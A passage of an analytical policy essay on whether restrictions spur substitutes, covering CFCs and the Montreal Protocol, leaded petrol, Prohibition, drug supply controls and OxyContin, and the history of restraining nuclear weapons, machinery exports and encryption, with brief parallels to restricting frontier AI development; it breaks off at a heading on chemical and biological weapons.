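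In a stronger version of the story, DuPont had secretly found a replacement, and the American government pushed for the treaty to give DuPont an advantage over its European competitors. Parson traces this version to a 1993 article that repeated claims from interviews with executives at ICI, the main British producer. ICI had an obvious interest in this account, since it made British resistance look like a reasonable response to an American trick.

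The best evidence for Parson's account may be DuPont's conduct between 1979 and 1986. The company worked on replacements when regulation looked likely, stopped when the threat receded and began again when it returned. The molecules were the same throughout, and DuPont's technical assessment barely changed. If the replacements had been close to commercial success on their own merits, DuPont would have had little reason to stop. The evidence is imperfect because scientific alarm rose along with the threat of regulation in 1985 and 1986, and DuPont may also have feared lawsuits or bad publicity.

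Sunstein's claim holds up better for the original 50% cut than for the later ban. Dugoua notes that companies could make large reductions by leaking less and recycling more. Some substitutes were also nearly ready for particular uses, and in 1988 the US food regulator approved HCFC-22 for fast-food packaging. She compares the problem to a hill that starts almost flat and then becomes steep. In 1987 companies could see how to make the easier cuts, and governments asked for about that much, but nobody knew how much the remaining cuts would cost.

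### What the patents show

Dugoua used patents and scientific articles to examine the dispute. She took 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and counted how many American patents and articles in a large journal database mentioned each one every year. A rise after 1987 could have reflected growth in chemical research generally, so she compared the 14 with 28 industrial chemicals that have nothing to do with ozone and whose counts had followed a similar trend before 1987.

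Before the treaty, an average of 5.4 patents a year mentioned each substitute. From 1988 to 1992, about 21 more patents a year mentioned each one than the comparison group would suggest, an increase of almost 400%. For articles, the increase was more than 500%. Mentions of the most promising molecules grew fastest. Patents mentioning HFC-134a, which later became the standard refrigerant in car air conditioners, went from about one a year to about 30.

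These percentages are probably too high, because one patent often mentions several of the molecules and Dugoua's first method counts it once for each. Her second method, called a synthetic control, treats the 14 molecules as a single group and compares it with a mixture of other chemicals, weighted to match the group's history before the treaty. This method gives smaller but still large increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles.

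The timing also counts against a secret breakthrough. Patent applications climbed gradually, and the difference from the comparison group became statistically significant only in 1989. If a company had been hiding a finished invention, it would have rushed to patent it before a competitor could once the treaty created a market, and applications would have jumped in the last months of 1987. Of the 566 companies that filed patents on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers filed 43% of the patents. It is very unlikely that all of them had been hiding old discoveries.

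In the weeks after Montreal, DuPont and Allied, another American producer, applied for several patents that other inventors went on to cite heavily, which fits Sunstein's account better. Dugoua accepts that the two companies probably had a head start on some technologies, but most of their patents, including most of the influential ones, came later.

The ozone hole was famous by 1988, so Dugoua checked whether pressure from consumers could explain the rise in patents. Patents also rose sharply on almost all of the six molecules she checked that have uses shoppers never see, such as cleaning precision parts.

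Patents do not show what a replacement cost or whether it worked well. They also miss recycling and better maintenance, which seem to explain much of the early fall in CFC use. The estimates combine the effect of the 1987 treaty with everything that followed it up to 1992, including the London amendment and American taxes on CFCs. Dugoua also took 12 of her molecules from a December 1988 report, by which time experts had some idea which candidates looked best. If chemists had studied other candidates earlier and given up on them, her counts miss that work and overstate the rise after 1987.

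Even with those caveats, the data are hard to reconcile with a transition that was mostly complete by 1987. They are consistent with one that had barely begun, in which companies knew the chemistry but had not yet done the expensive work.

### Bringing in the countries with less to gain

DuPont's research would have been worth much less if companies elsewhere could have gone on selling CFCs. Under the treaty's trade ban, a country that imported its CFCs had to join or lose its supply. DeSombre points out that this threat was weak against countries that could make their own. China and India could have stayed out and supplied other outsiders, and one forecast predicted that the two would use a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. By the time of the London negotiations, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only large CFC users in the developing world that had joined.

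In London, the parties responded by setting up the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay poorer ones' extra costs of switching to replacements. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee, and any vote needs a majority of each group. China joined at once and India followed in 1992. By early 1999 rich countries had paid in more than $847 million, and the committee had approved nearly 3,000 projects.

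The fund paid for permitted substitutes in countries where they were not cheap. It also created a bad incentive, because a developing country could let its factories expand during its ten-year grace period, collect the profits and later ask the fund to pay for closing them. In 1996 China applied for money to convert a plant that made halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, while it was building new halon plants. The committee had already ruled out money for any plant built after August 1995, and it then changed its rules to refuse requests like China's.

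### Smuggling and the return of CFC-11

By the mid-1990s, drivers and factories in rich countries could buy legal replacements for nearly every use of CFCs, but many still bought CFCs illegally. In some American ports, CFCs were second only to narcotics in the value of smuggled goods, and industry sources estimated that up to 20% of the CFCs in use came from the black market.

Most of the demand for smuggled CFCs came from car air conditioners. Converting an old one to a new refrigerant cost between $200 and $800, while a garage that refilled it with smuggled CFC could undercut its rivals and still make up to $2,000 on a canister. American taxes made the problem worse. The tax on the most common CFCs rose from $1.37 a pound in 1990 to $5.35 by 1995. This made replacements a better buy than legal CFCs, as Congress intended, but it did the same for smuggled CFCs. Unless someone guards the border,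 a tax on a restricted product helps smugglers as well as sellers of legal substitutes. DeSombre thought the damage would be temporary, because old cars wear out and new ones used the new refrigerant. She also judged that the tax had reduced CFC use by far more than the amount smuggled in.

A more serious violation came to light in 2018. Countries had reported almost no production since 2010 of CFC-11, once the main gas for blowing foam, though old foam and equipment still leaked it. Because CFC-11 breaks down at a slow and fairly well-known rate, scientists can work out yearly emissions from how fast its concentration falls. Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by roughly 25%, from about 54,000 tonnes a year to about 67,000. Leaks from old foam should have been shrinking, so somebody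 was almost certainly making the gas again.

The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a source in the north. To locate it, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Both recorded pulses of CFC-11 when the wind blew from certain directions. By tracing the winds backwards with computer models, they found that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. They couldn't locate the rest, partly because much of the world is too far from any suitable station.

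The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile approached Chinese foam makers. Eighteen companies admitted using CFC-11 and told the group that it was cheaper than the legal alternatives and made better foam. One of those alternatives, HCFC-141b, had come under limits in 2013 because it also harms ozone, though much less. Those limits may have pushed some foam makers back to CFC-11 by making HCFC-141b scarcer, but the only evidence for this is the timing.

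After the reports, Chinese authorities inspected foam factories and closed illegal producers. Global emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to about 52,000 in 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their pre-2013 level. Enforcement is the most likely explanation because emissions fell so quickly.

The foam makers had legal substitutes for CFCs, and China had accepted about $150 million from the Multilateral Fund to close its CFC factories. Some foam makers used CFCs anyway, because they were slightly cheaper and the chance of getting caught was close to zero. The violation went undetected for about five years, and might have gone undetected for longer if scientists hadn't kept measuring CFC levels when most people thought the problem was solved.

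### Leaded petrol

Substitutes for leaded petrol much more clearly came before the rule. Thomas Midgley, the General Motors engineer who later helped develop CFCs, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound prevents knocking, which happens when petrol ignites too early in the engine. Midgley knew that alcohol also prevented knocking, and refiners later learned to make petrol that resists it without any additive, by processing the petrol further. Lead was the cheapest method, by a few cents a gallon or less. It also poisoned people, especially children, whose brains it damages.

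So a permitted substitute existed for half a century without displacing lead, because refiners had no reason to pay even a little more for a benefit that went to other people's children. This is compatible with the first view, but the substitutes did not replace lead until governments acted.

From 1974 the EPA required larger American petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol, to protect catalytic converters. It also limited the average amount of lead in petrol, and in 1982 it let refiners trade lead credits. Suppose the limit is 1.1 grams per gallon. A modern refinery that sells 10 million gallons with 0.9 grams per gallon has used 2 million grams less lead than it was allowed. It can sell that amount as credits to an older refinery, which may then use 1.3 grams per gallon in its own 10 million gallons. The total is the same as if both had met the limit, but the refinery that can cut lead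 more cheaply makes the cut. When the EPA lowered the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and 0.1 grams in January 1986, it also let refiners save credits for use until the end of 1987.

The EPA predicted in 1985 that the stricter limit would cost refiners about $600 million in 1986. It put the benefits at about $7.8 billion, mostly from lower blood pressure in adults, which was the most disputed part of the estimate. Without that part, the estimated benefits were still about three times the cost. The agency also expected trading to save refiners around $250 million a year, about a fifth of what they would otherwise have spent.

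Nobody can directly observe what refiners spent on removing lead, since they were changing their plants for other reasons too. Credit prices offer a rough check: refiners reportedly paid less than 1 cent per gram at first and about 4 cents after the limit became stricter. A refiner will not pay more for a credit than it would cost to remove the lead itself, so removing the last gram from a gallon seems to have cost around 4 cents at most. That is consistent with the EPA's view that the change was affordable, though the price covers only the most expensive grams and doesn't show the total cost.

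Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell found that, between 1971 and 1995, stricter lead limits prompted more refineries to install isomerisation, a process that rearranges petrol molecules to resist knocking. Under trading, the refineries that could install it most cheaply were especially likely to do so. The lead rules spread a known technology through the industry, whereas the CFC rules also forced companies to finish developing substitutes.

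Some drivers, meanwhile, put leaded petrol in cars that needed unleaded because it was a few cents cheaper. New cars had a narrow filler opening that a leaded nozzle could not fit, but drivers could use a funnel. EPA surveys in the early 1980s found that more than a tenth of drivers whose cars needed unleaded petrol were using leaded, which destroyed the catalytic converter. Policing millions of drivers was nearly impossible, so the lasting solution was to regulate the few hundred refineries. Once refineries had almost stopped adding lead, drivers had little opportunity to misuse leaded petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996.

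Sunstein remarks that the American government phased down both lead and ozone-depleting chemicals gradually, which gave companies time to develop and market substitutes. Elsewhere the phase-down of lead took far longer. In 2002, when the United Nations Environment Programme began a campaign against leaded petrol, more than 100 countries still used it. Algeria, the last, stopped selling it for cars in July 2021, almost half a century after the first American rules. (Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.)

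A simple version of the first view does not easily explain the delay. The alternatives were well known, and the harm fell mostly on the country that burned the petrol, so each government had good reason to act alone. Barrett's treaty model would imply that no treaty was needed. But some countries had old refineries that were expensive to convert, and those that waited faced no threat of a trade ban like the one in the Montreal Protocol. Innospec, the last large maker of the lead additive for cars, also worked to keep its market, and in 2010 it pleaded guilty to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying the additive.

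### Evidence that would settle the dispute

For lead and spray cans, the substitute clearly came first. For refrigeration, Parson has the better case, but his account and Dugoua's data don't settle how much of the fall in cost the treaty caused. The most direct evidence would be the producers' records from 1980 to 1988 of their research budgets, toxicity test results and internal estimates of what each replacement would cost. If DuPont had a refrigerant that had passed its main tests before September 1987, Sunstein would be right about refrigeration as well as the easy cuts. If DuPont's internal forecasts were still as pessimistic as its public ones, and improved only as research spending rose in 1988, that would come close to proving Parson's point.

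Records from one industry still wouldn't show how often a rule leads to a substitute, and CFCs are famous because substitutes did appear. For a fair test, researchers would list strict rules without regard to how they turned out and record what experts at the time thought a substitute would cost in each case. They would then count how many had a cheap substitute ten years later, including the rules that governments weakened or dropped because none appeared. They should also include products that governments considered regulating but never did, since some substitutes would have become cheap anyway. DuPont's pause in substitute research from 1981 to 1986 is a small piece of that evidence, and it suggests that, at least for refrigerants, governments that waited for a cheap substitute before regulating would have waited a long time.

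## What happens when users have no equal legal substitute: alcohol and drugs

Manufacturers that gave up CFCs and refiners that gave up lead could switch to legal substitutes that did the same job. Drinkers had no such option when the United States banned the sale of alcohol in 1920, and neither did people addicted to methamphetamine or opioids when their supply shrank. If demand for such goods is inelastic, the model of illegal goods described earlier predicts that restrictions will reduce use only by making the goods much more expensive, and that many buyers will keep paying sellers who evade them.

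Critics often say that restrictions on alcohol and drugs failed. They may mean that consumption did not fall, that reducing it cost too much, or that the harm moved elsewhere. These are different problems, since a ban could halve drinking and still be ruinously expensive.

### How much Americans drank under Prohibition

From January 1920 to December 1933, the US Constitution banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drinks, though not drinking itself. Brewers could still sell "near beer" with less than 0.5% alcohol, which few drinkers considered an equal substitute.

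Nobody kept records of illegal sales, so economists have to infer alcohol consumption from its effects. *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (Miron and Zwiebel, 1991) uses statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to between 60% and 70% over the next several years. Consumption stayed almost the same just after the ban ended, then returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level over the following decade.

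If consumption barely changed when alcohol became legal again, the ban may have had little effect by then, or poverty and taxes may have replaced it as the reason people drank less. The ban ended during the Great Depression, when many people could not afford to drink as much as before, and governments taxed legal alcohol.

The proxies are also weak. The usual one is deaths from cirrhosis, a liver disease that heavy drinking often causes. These deaths fall quickly when heavy drinkers stop, because their livers partly recover, but the disease can take decades to kill people who start drinking heavily. Cirrhosis deaths would therefore have reflected the initial fall in drinking fairly well and missed much of the later rise. Arrests for drunkenness also depend on how keen the police are to make them. Deaths from alcohol poisoning could have risen because bootleg liquor was dirtier, even if people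 drank less.

Miron's later work found smaller effects. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, tested a range of assumptions about what else influenced drinking, and concluded that Prohibition had a modest effect and may even have increased consumption. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, found that state bans had little impact on cirrhosis, but estimated that national Prohibition reduced it by about 10% to 20%. They also thought that federal policies from before 1920 might have contributed to a decline already under way. The early collapse in drinking seems fairly well established. For the later years, estimates range from a 30% to 40% fall to a possible rise, too wide a range to support a confident conclusion.

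The historian Jack Blocker defends Prohibition as a public health measure in Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, arguing that it changed drinking habits drastically and kept consumption per person down long after it ended. If he is right, the lack of a jump in drinking after repeal in 1933 doesn't show that the ban had stopped working, because people who had never acquired the habit would not start as soon as bars reopened. But American culture was already deeply hostile to alcohol when Prohibition began, and many states had voted for their own bans, so some of the fall may have come from those attitudes rather than the law.

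Blocker also argues that Prohibition did not create organised crime, because organised crime survived repeal. This argument is less persuasive, since gangs that grew rich on alcohol could have moved into other trades.

### Why the price of illegal alcohol matters

Reliable price data for the period do not exist either. Miron suggests that Prohibition may have done little because sellers could evade the law cheaply and so did not have to charge much more. But the Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* cites retail prices that the economist Irving Fisher used to show that the ban was working, with beer up by more than 700% and spirits by 270%.

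The disagreement affects estimates of how expensive the ban was. The table assumes that drinking settled at 65% of its old level and that people's taste for alcohol had not changed. For each price, it shows the elasticity of demand that would explain this fall and how much buyers would have spent in total.

| New price, as a multiple of the old price | Elasticity that would explain the fall | Total spending, as a multiple of the old total |
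|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 2.6 |

If the price rose by half, buyers spent about as much as before, but if it quadrupled, they spent 2.6 times as much, and the illegal trade used up most of that money. So the same fall in drinking could have come from a fairly cheap ban or a very costly one. Tastes may well have changed too. Miron says the ban may have made alcohol more attractive because it was forbidden, while Blocker's account implies that many people lost interest in it.

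The ban also seems to have pushed drinkers towards stronger drinks. By Fisher's prices, beer cost at least eight times as much as before and spirits 3.7 times as much, so spirits became less than half as expensive relative to beer. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes prohibitions, explains that avoiding detection is the largest cost of selling an illegal product, and that whiskey takes up much less room than beer. It reports that Americans ended up drinking more spirits than before the ban. Total drinking could therefore have fallen while some drinkers moved to a more dangerous product.

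### The 1995 action against methamphetamine suppliers

Authorities can also target the inputs to an illegal market. In mid-1995 the US government moved against companies that supplied precursors, the chemicals used to make methamphetamine illegally. A few companies distributed most of these chemicals, so the government could try to disrupt the supply by targeting them. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) measured the effects of this intervention.

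| Measure | Initial change | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its earlier level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Near its earlier level after 18 months |
| Hospital admissions | Fell by 50% | Near their earlier level after 18 months |
| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell by 35% | Near their earlier level after 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among people under arrest also fell, by 55%, which is good evidence that supply restrictions can reduce consumption. If hospital admissions tracked use and only the price changed, a tripled price that halved consumption would imply an elasticity of about 0.6, close to the usual estimates for illegal drugs, and users would have been spending about 50% more in total. This calculation is rough because weaker drugs probably put fewer people in hospital for the same amount consumed.

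Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in property or violent crime, and robberies may have increased. Higher prices could explain this if fewer people bought the drug but those who kept buying needed more money to pay for it.

The recovery suggests that producers found other sources. Dobkin and Nicosia think the disruption was possibly the US Drug Enforcement Administration's greatest success against the supply of a major illegal drug. They attribute the success to the concentration of suppliers, and warn that it may be hard to repeat for cocaine and heroin, whose sources are less centralised.

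Other precursor controls have had mixed results. Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray (2025), in *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?*, reviewed 26 studies of 37 interventions, mostly in the United States and mostly against methamphetamine. They judged 14 effective and 23 ineffective. The effects of the successful ones lasted between a few months and seven years. One doubled the price, and another cut recent drug use by 43%. The unsuccessful ones targeted chemicals that producers were not using, concentrated on small operations, or failed when suppliers found new sources or routes. Nearly all the studies tracked trends before and after a rule, and seven of them had a high risk that some other event had influenced the results.

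A seven-year effect is long enough to be worthwhile, so a recovery as quick as the one after 1995 is not inevitable, though it seems to be common. *Analysis of the UK Government's 10-Year Drugs Strategy* cites interruptions of the heroin supply in Australia in 2000 and in Western Europe in 2010. Both were temporary, and no one has fully explained either.

### The reformulation of OxyContin

OxyContin is a prescription painkiller that releases a large dose of an opioid over 12 hours. People who misused it could crush the pill to get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, stopped shipping the old pill and replaced it with one that was much harder to crush. The drug was not banned, patients could still take it as intended, and its price did not change. But the new pill lacked the feature that had attracted many of the people who misused the drug, and they had no legal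 substitute for that feature.

Heroin deaths in the United States then more than tripled, from 1.0 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.4 in 2014. Much else was happening in drug policy at the time, so Alpert, Powell and Pacula tried to isolate the new pill's effect in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (2018). They expected it to be largest in states where more people had misused the old pill. Between 2004 and 2009, the share of people who did so each year ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island.

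National misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% after the change, and by nearly half in the states where it had been highest. Before 2010, states with high and low misuse had almost the same heroin death rate and the same trend, but their death rates diverged afterwards. On one of Alpert and colleagues' estimates, each additional percentage point of earlier misuse led to about 2.8 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013. The gap in earlier misuse between Illinois and Rhode Island would then mean about 2.5 extra deaths per 100,000 in Rhode Island, more than twice the national heroin death rate in 2010.

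Alpert and colleagues calculate that the reformulation may explain as much as 80% of the rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths, because the rise in heroin deaths offset any fall in deaths from other opioids. The heroin result is more reliable than the net result, because deaths from other opioids had already been growing faster in the states with high misuse, which makes it harder to tell how they would have changed without the new pill.

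In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) used monthly data to test whether the timing of the rise in heroin deaths fits a causal link to the reformulation. They estimated from the data when the trend in heroin deaths most likely changed, and the result was September 2010, the month after the reformulation. None of the seven other opioids for which they had shipment data showed a significant downturn at that time, so a general crackdown on painkillers is an unlikely explanation.

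Evans and colleagues then divided the states into four groups by whether they had received a lot of oxycodone, the active ingredient in OxyContin, and whether they already had many heroin deaths, which the researchers took as a sign that heroin was easy to get. Heroin deaths rose fastest where both were high. In those states, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall relative to the earlier trend. In states with a lot of oxycodone but little heroin, the growth in combined deaths slowed. The original pill had disappeared everywhere, so the difference probably came from how easily people could find an illegal substitute. Nationally, Evans and colleagues could not rule out that each death prevented by the new pill was replaced by a heroin death.

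Deaths could stay level even if most people who misused OxyContin did not switch to heroin. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.15% of people who use painkillers recreationally die of an opioid overdose each year, compared with 0.5% of heroin users. Suppose 10,000 people lose access to the pill. At those rates, about 15 of them would have died each year had they kept using it. If 7,000 stop using opioids and 3,000 turn to heroin, the number of users falls by 70%, but about 15 people still die each year.

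These findings cover only the first few years. A pill that is hard to crush might prevent new addictions, but that benefit would take a long time to appear. Evans and colleagues roughly estimate that this could eventually prevent about 120 deaths a year. But overdose deaths kept rising as dealers began mixing fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, into heroin.

### Different failures need different remedies

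If consumption has not fallen, stricter enforcement may help, as it did for a few months in 1995. If consumption has fallen but the policy has caused too much harm, stricter enforcement may make matters worse, and a taxed legal product, which is roughly what replaced Prohibition, could be the better policy. Neither remedy helps users who have switched to something more harmful. After OxyContin was reformulated, making the new pill even harder to crush would not have helped people already using heroin. Alpert told the American Economic Association that disrupting the supply of a single drug may be inadequate, and that treating addiction might be more effective.

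The choice of remedy also depends on whether demand has had time to grow. WBHM's *The record-breaking cocaine boom* describes how a surge in cocaine production after 2015 lowered prices and attracted more users. Ben Hansen, an economist who studied it, calls cocaine an "experience good", because people who try it learn to want it. Such a product should be easier to restrict before it spreads than to take away afterwards.

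### How far this applies to a few large firms

Frontier AI has only a few large developers, while illegal drugs come from many small sellers who are easy to replace. How quickly drug markets recover may therefore be a poor guide to how quickly a restricted AI industry would recover.

During Prohibition, large brewers mostly closed or switched to other products, and thousands of small illegal producers took their place. Counting the legal firms is therefore not enough to predict the number of sellers under a ban, which also depends on how small a producer can be and still make the product. People could make liquor in a shed, but very few organisations could train a frontier model, so a ban on training should attract far fewer new producers than the ban on alcohol did. Running a model that has already been released takes far fewer resources, so the comparison with alcohol is closer there.

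Of the three cases, OxyContin comes closest to a market with few sellers, because Purdue was the only legal producer. Alpert and colleagues point out that no competitor could step in to supply the old pill. Purdue changed its product for the entire country, so the authorities did not need to catch anyone. By December 2011, as pharmacies used up their stock, the old version accounted for only 0.6% of OxyContin prescriptions. Heroin deaths rose despite this nearly complete control over the supplier, because a different product was available from different sellers. A government that controlled every frontier developer within its borders could face the same problem if users found a more dangerous model elsewhere.

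### Elasticity or the number of sellers?

None of these studies directly compares the effect of elasticity with that of the number of sellers. Evans and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of substitutes, because Purdue withdrew the old pill in every state while access to heroin varied. The precursor controls are better for isolating the effect of the number of sellers, because most of them targeted the same drug but the concentration of suppliers differed. For each of the 37 interventions that Giommoni and colleagues reviewed, researchers could record how many suppliers handled the chemical beforehand and how quickly a new one could have started. Dobkin and Nicosia's single case can't prove that the number of sellers matters in general. If it does, controls on concentrated suppliers should have worked for longer, even though users wanted the drug just as much.

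To test elasticity as well, researchers would need products that differ in how badly buyers want them but have equally few suppliers. Prescription medicines with a single manufacturer might work, because some have close alternatives and others have none, and production sometimes stops for reasons unrelated to demand, such as factory contamination. Researchers could record how far use fell, how much buyers paid, and how many months passed before illegal or foreign supplies appeared. If elasticity matters more, those supplies would appear soonest for medicines without alternatives, even when they are difficult to make. If the difficulty of entering the market matters more, they would appear soonest for medicines that a small laboratory can produce, and patients who need medicines that are harder to make would go without, however much they are willing to pay.

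## Can states hold back a technology that nothing else matches?

Illegal markets in alcohol and drugs survived because millions of people kept buying. Far fewer governments decide whether to build a weapon or allow an industry, and they can bargain with one another. Barnett and colleagues nevertheless claim that governments will fail to prevent any technology that brings quick and overwhelming advantages. Their essay gives each historical example only a sentence or two, and some of them show something different when examined in detail.

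A government that fears a technology can try to prevent anyone from developing it, delay it, stop it from spreading, or regulate its use. Barnett and colleagues claim only that prevention is hopeless, but most of their examples concern the spread or use of technologies that already existed. Britain had the machines it refused to export, and Americans had the encryption that their government tried to keep from foreigners. Catholic monarchies licensed printers and did not try to abolish printing. Human cloning is the only example in which governments set out to prevent development, and Barnett and colleagues admit that it looks like a counterexample.

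Governments' failure to stop a technology from spreading may be weak evidence about whether they could have prevented its invention. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay from the research group AI Impacts, argues that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping its spread. Someone who copies an invention already knows that it works. Inventing it usually takes a rare cluster of talent and money in one or a few cities, and such a cluster does not simply move abroad when regulation crushes it. But prevention has to succeed everywhere, whereas slowing the spread can be useful even if a few countries acquire the technology.

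| Case | Advantage | Nearest substitute | What an authority could monitor | How long and how fully restraint lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | An ally's nuclear protection | Uranium, reactors and enrichment plants | Nine states have them after 80 years |
| Machinery exports | Large | Hand work and inferior machines | Cargo, but not what workers remembered | About 70 years, with leaks throughout |
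| Encryption | Large | Weaker or foreign encryption | Very little once programs were online | Four decades, then collapse in the 1990s |
| Chemical weapons | Modest | Conventional explosives | Factories and declared stocks | Most states, with some serious violations |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons | Little, since laboratories look alike | No open programmes, but a vast secret one |
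| Human cloning | Slow for states | Other fertility treatment | Clinics and children's DNA | Nearly 30 years with no confirmed case |
| Nuclear power | Moderate | Coal, gas and dams | Every reactor site | Decades in some countries, never in others |

### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear weapons once international controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Britain, France and China had the bomb by 1964. President Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have it in the 1970s.

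Only nine states have nuclear weapons, with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them (Kristensen and Korda, *World nuclear forces*, 2026). Many others could have built them. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), cited estimates that 40 or more countries knew how to make a bomb. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas writes that governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. South Africa even dismantled the six bombs it had built.

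This is partly because bombs are hard to make in secret. They need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either takes large plants and specialised equipment. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, countries without the bomb promise not to build one and get access to civilian nuclear technology in return. IAEA inspectors check that nobody diverts material from civilian plants. They can't stop a determined government, but they may give others time to react. Four of the nine nuclear states are outside the treaty: India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

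Alliances gave some governments less reason to want a nuclear bomb. Barnett and colleagues find that no conventional weapon matches nuclear ones, but a government in Bonn or Tokyo could rely instead on an American promise to retaliate on its behalf, which was a permitted though imperfect substitute. French leaders doubted that an American president would risk New York to save Paris, so they built their own bomb.

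The United States also threatened countries that started weapons programmes. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple had done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of the political scientist. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that the number fell because American sanctions became a credible threat in the late 1970s. Sanctions have deterred countries from starting programmes, though they have rarely stopped one already under way.

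Sanctions can therefore look useless even when they work well. Suppose 20 governments would like a bomb, but 15 depend so heavily on American trade and protection that sanctions would hurt them more than a bomb would help, so they never try to build one. The other five are isolated regimes with little to lose, and they continue despite sanctions. Someone who studied only the sanctions the United States imposed would find five failures in five cases, although the threat of sanctions had deterred three-quarters of the governments that wanted a bomb.

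Miller supports this with statistics covering 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of South Korea and Taiwan, which both gave up nuclear weapons programmes under American pressure. A reviewer of his later book for ISSF, a forum on international security, found the argument convincing. But countries that depended on the United States often had its military protection too, so it is hard to tell how much the threat of sanctions mattered and how much American protection substituted for nuclear weapons. Sanctions also deter only governments that expect to be spared if they hold back. The Washington think tank CNAS (2019) argues that American conduct towards Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya has badly damaged that expectation.

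Iran shows how fragile the system has become. The United States and Israel bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and inspectors have not visited them since, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The IAEA does not know exactly where one declared enrichment plant is. It also cannot verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade, although its rules call for monthly checks, according to The Insider's *AP*. On 12 November 2026 the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader asked the authorities to study leaving the NPT. Iran remains a member for now and officially does not seek a bomb, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026).

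SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks armaments, describes the non-proliferation regime as under stress and American promises to defend allies as less credible than before. If several of those allies now built nuclear weapons, that would support the substitutes view, because they would have abandoned restraint when their substitute, American protection, became unreliable.

Both sides of the debate can cite nuclear weapons as evidence because they have different aims in mind. No rule prohibited developing the bomb before 1945, and attempts to abolish it afterwards failed. Attempts to limit its spread did much better than Kennedy feared, and no country has used one in war since Nagasaki. The most powerful bomb ever tested exploded in 1961, and AI Impacts thinks test bans probably helped prevent larger tests. Another likely reason is that accurate missiles made enormous bombs unnecessary.

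### Machines and programs that people could copy

Britain banned the export of certain textile tools in 1774 and later widened the ban, while other laws forbade skilled workers to emigrate. British machines made yarn far more cheaply than hand spinners could, so foreigners had a strong reason to get them. Customs officers could search ships for machines, but not for designs that a mechanic had memorized. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to New York in 1789 and built working machines in Rhode Island. A decade later, Lieven Bauwens smuggled spinning machines to Belgium.

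Parliament let skilled workers emigrate from 1824, began to license some machinery exports in 1825 and repealed the rest of the ban on exporting machinery in 1843. Barnett and colleagues are right that the ban failed to keep the industry in Britain. It may still have delayed competitors, but other countries also had reasons to mechanise later, such as cheaper labour or more expensive coal, so the length of any delay the ban caused is hard to estimate.

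American controls on encryption collapsed faster. The government had classed cryptography as a munition since 1954, and export licences were a workable control while encryption mostly came in machines for armies and banks. By the 1990s, it was a program that anyone could copy for free. Barnett and colleagues say that efforts to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s failed within five years, but that leaves out the earlier period when licensing was workable.

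In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon appeared abroad. Investigators pursued him for three years and then dropped the case without charging him. Export controls covered software but not books, so supporters legally exported the program by printing its code, shipping the book to Europe and scanning it back into a computer. Foreign programmers could also write their own versions, because academics had published the underlying mathematics in the 1970s.

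Meanwhile, American companies had to sell weaker products overseas. A typical export version used a 40-bit key, which has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. A 128-bit key, which companies could sell at home, has about 300 million billion billion times as many values. Foreign customers had little reason to accept the weaker version, so the companies lobbied against the rule. A federal court also held that source code is speech protected by the US Constitution. In 1996 the government abandoned the Clipper Chip, its proposed encryption device with a built-in way for police to read messages, and in 2000 it lifted most of the export controls.

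Anyone with a leaked copy of PGP could duplicate it for users worldwide, but someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain uranium. Many users had no good substitute for either technology, so the outcomes probably differed more because of what inspectors could see and what someone with a copy still had to make.

### Chemical and biological weapons

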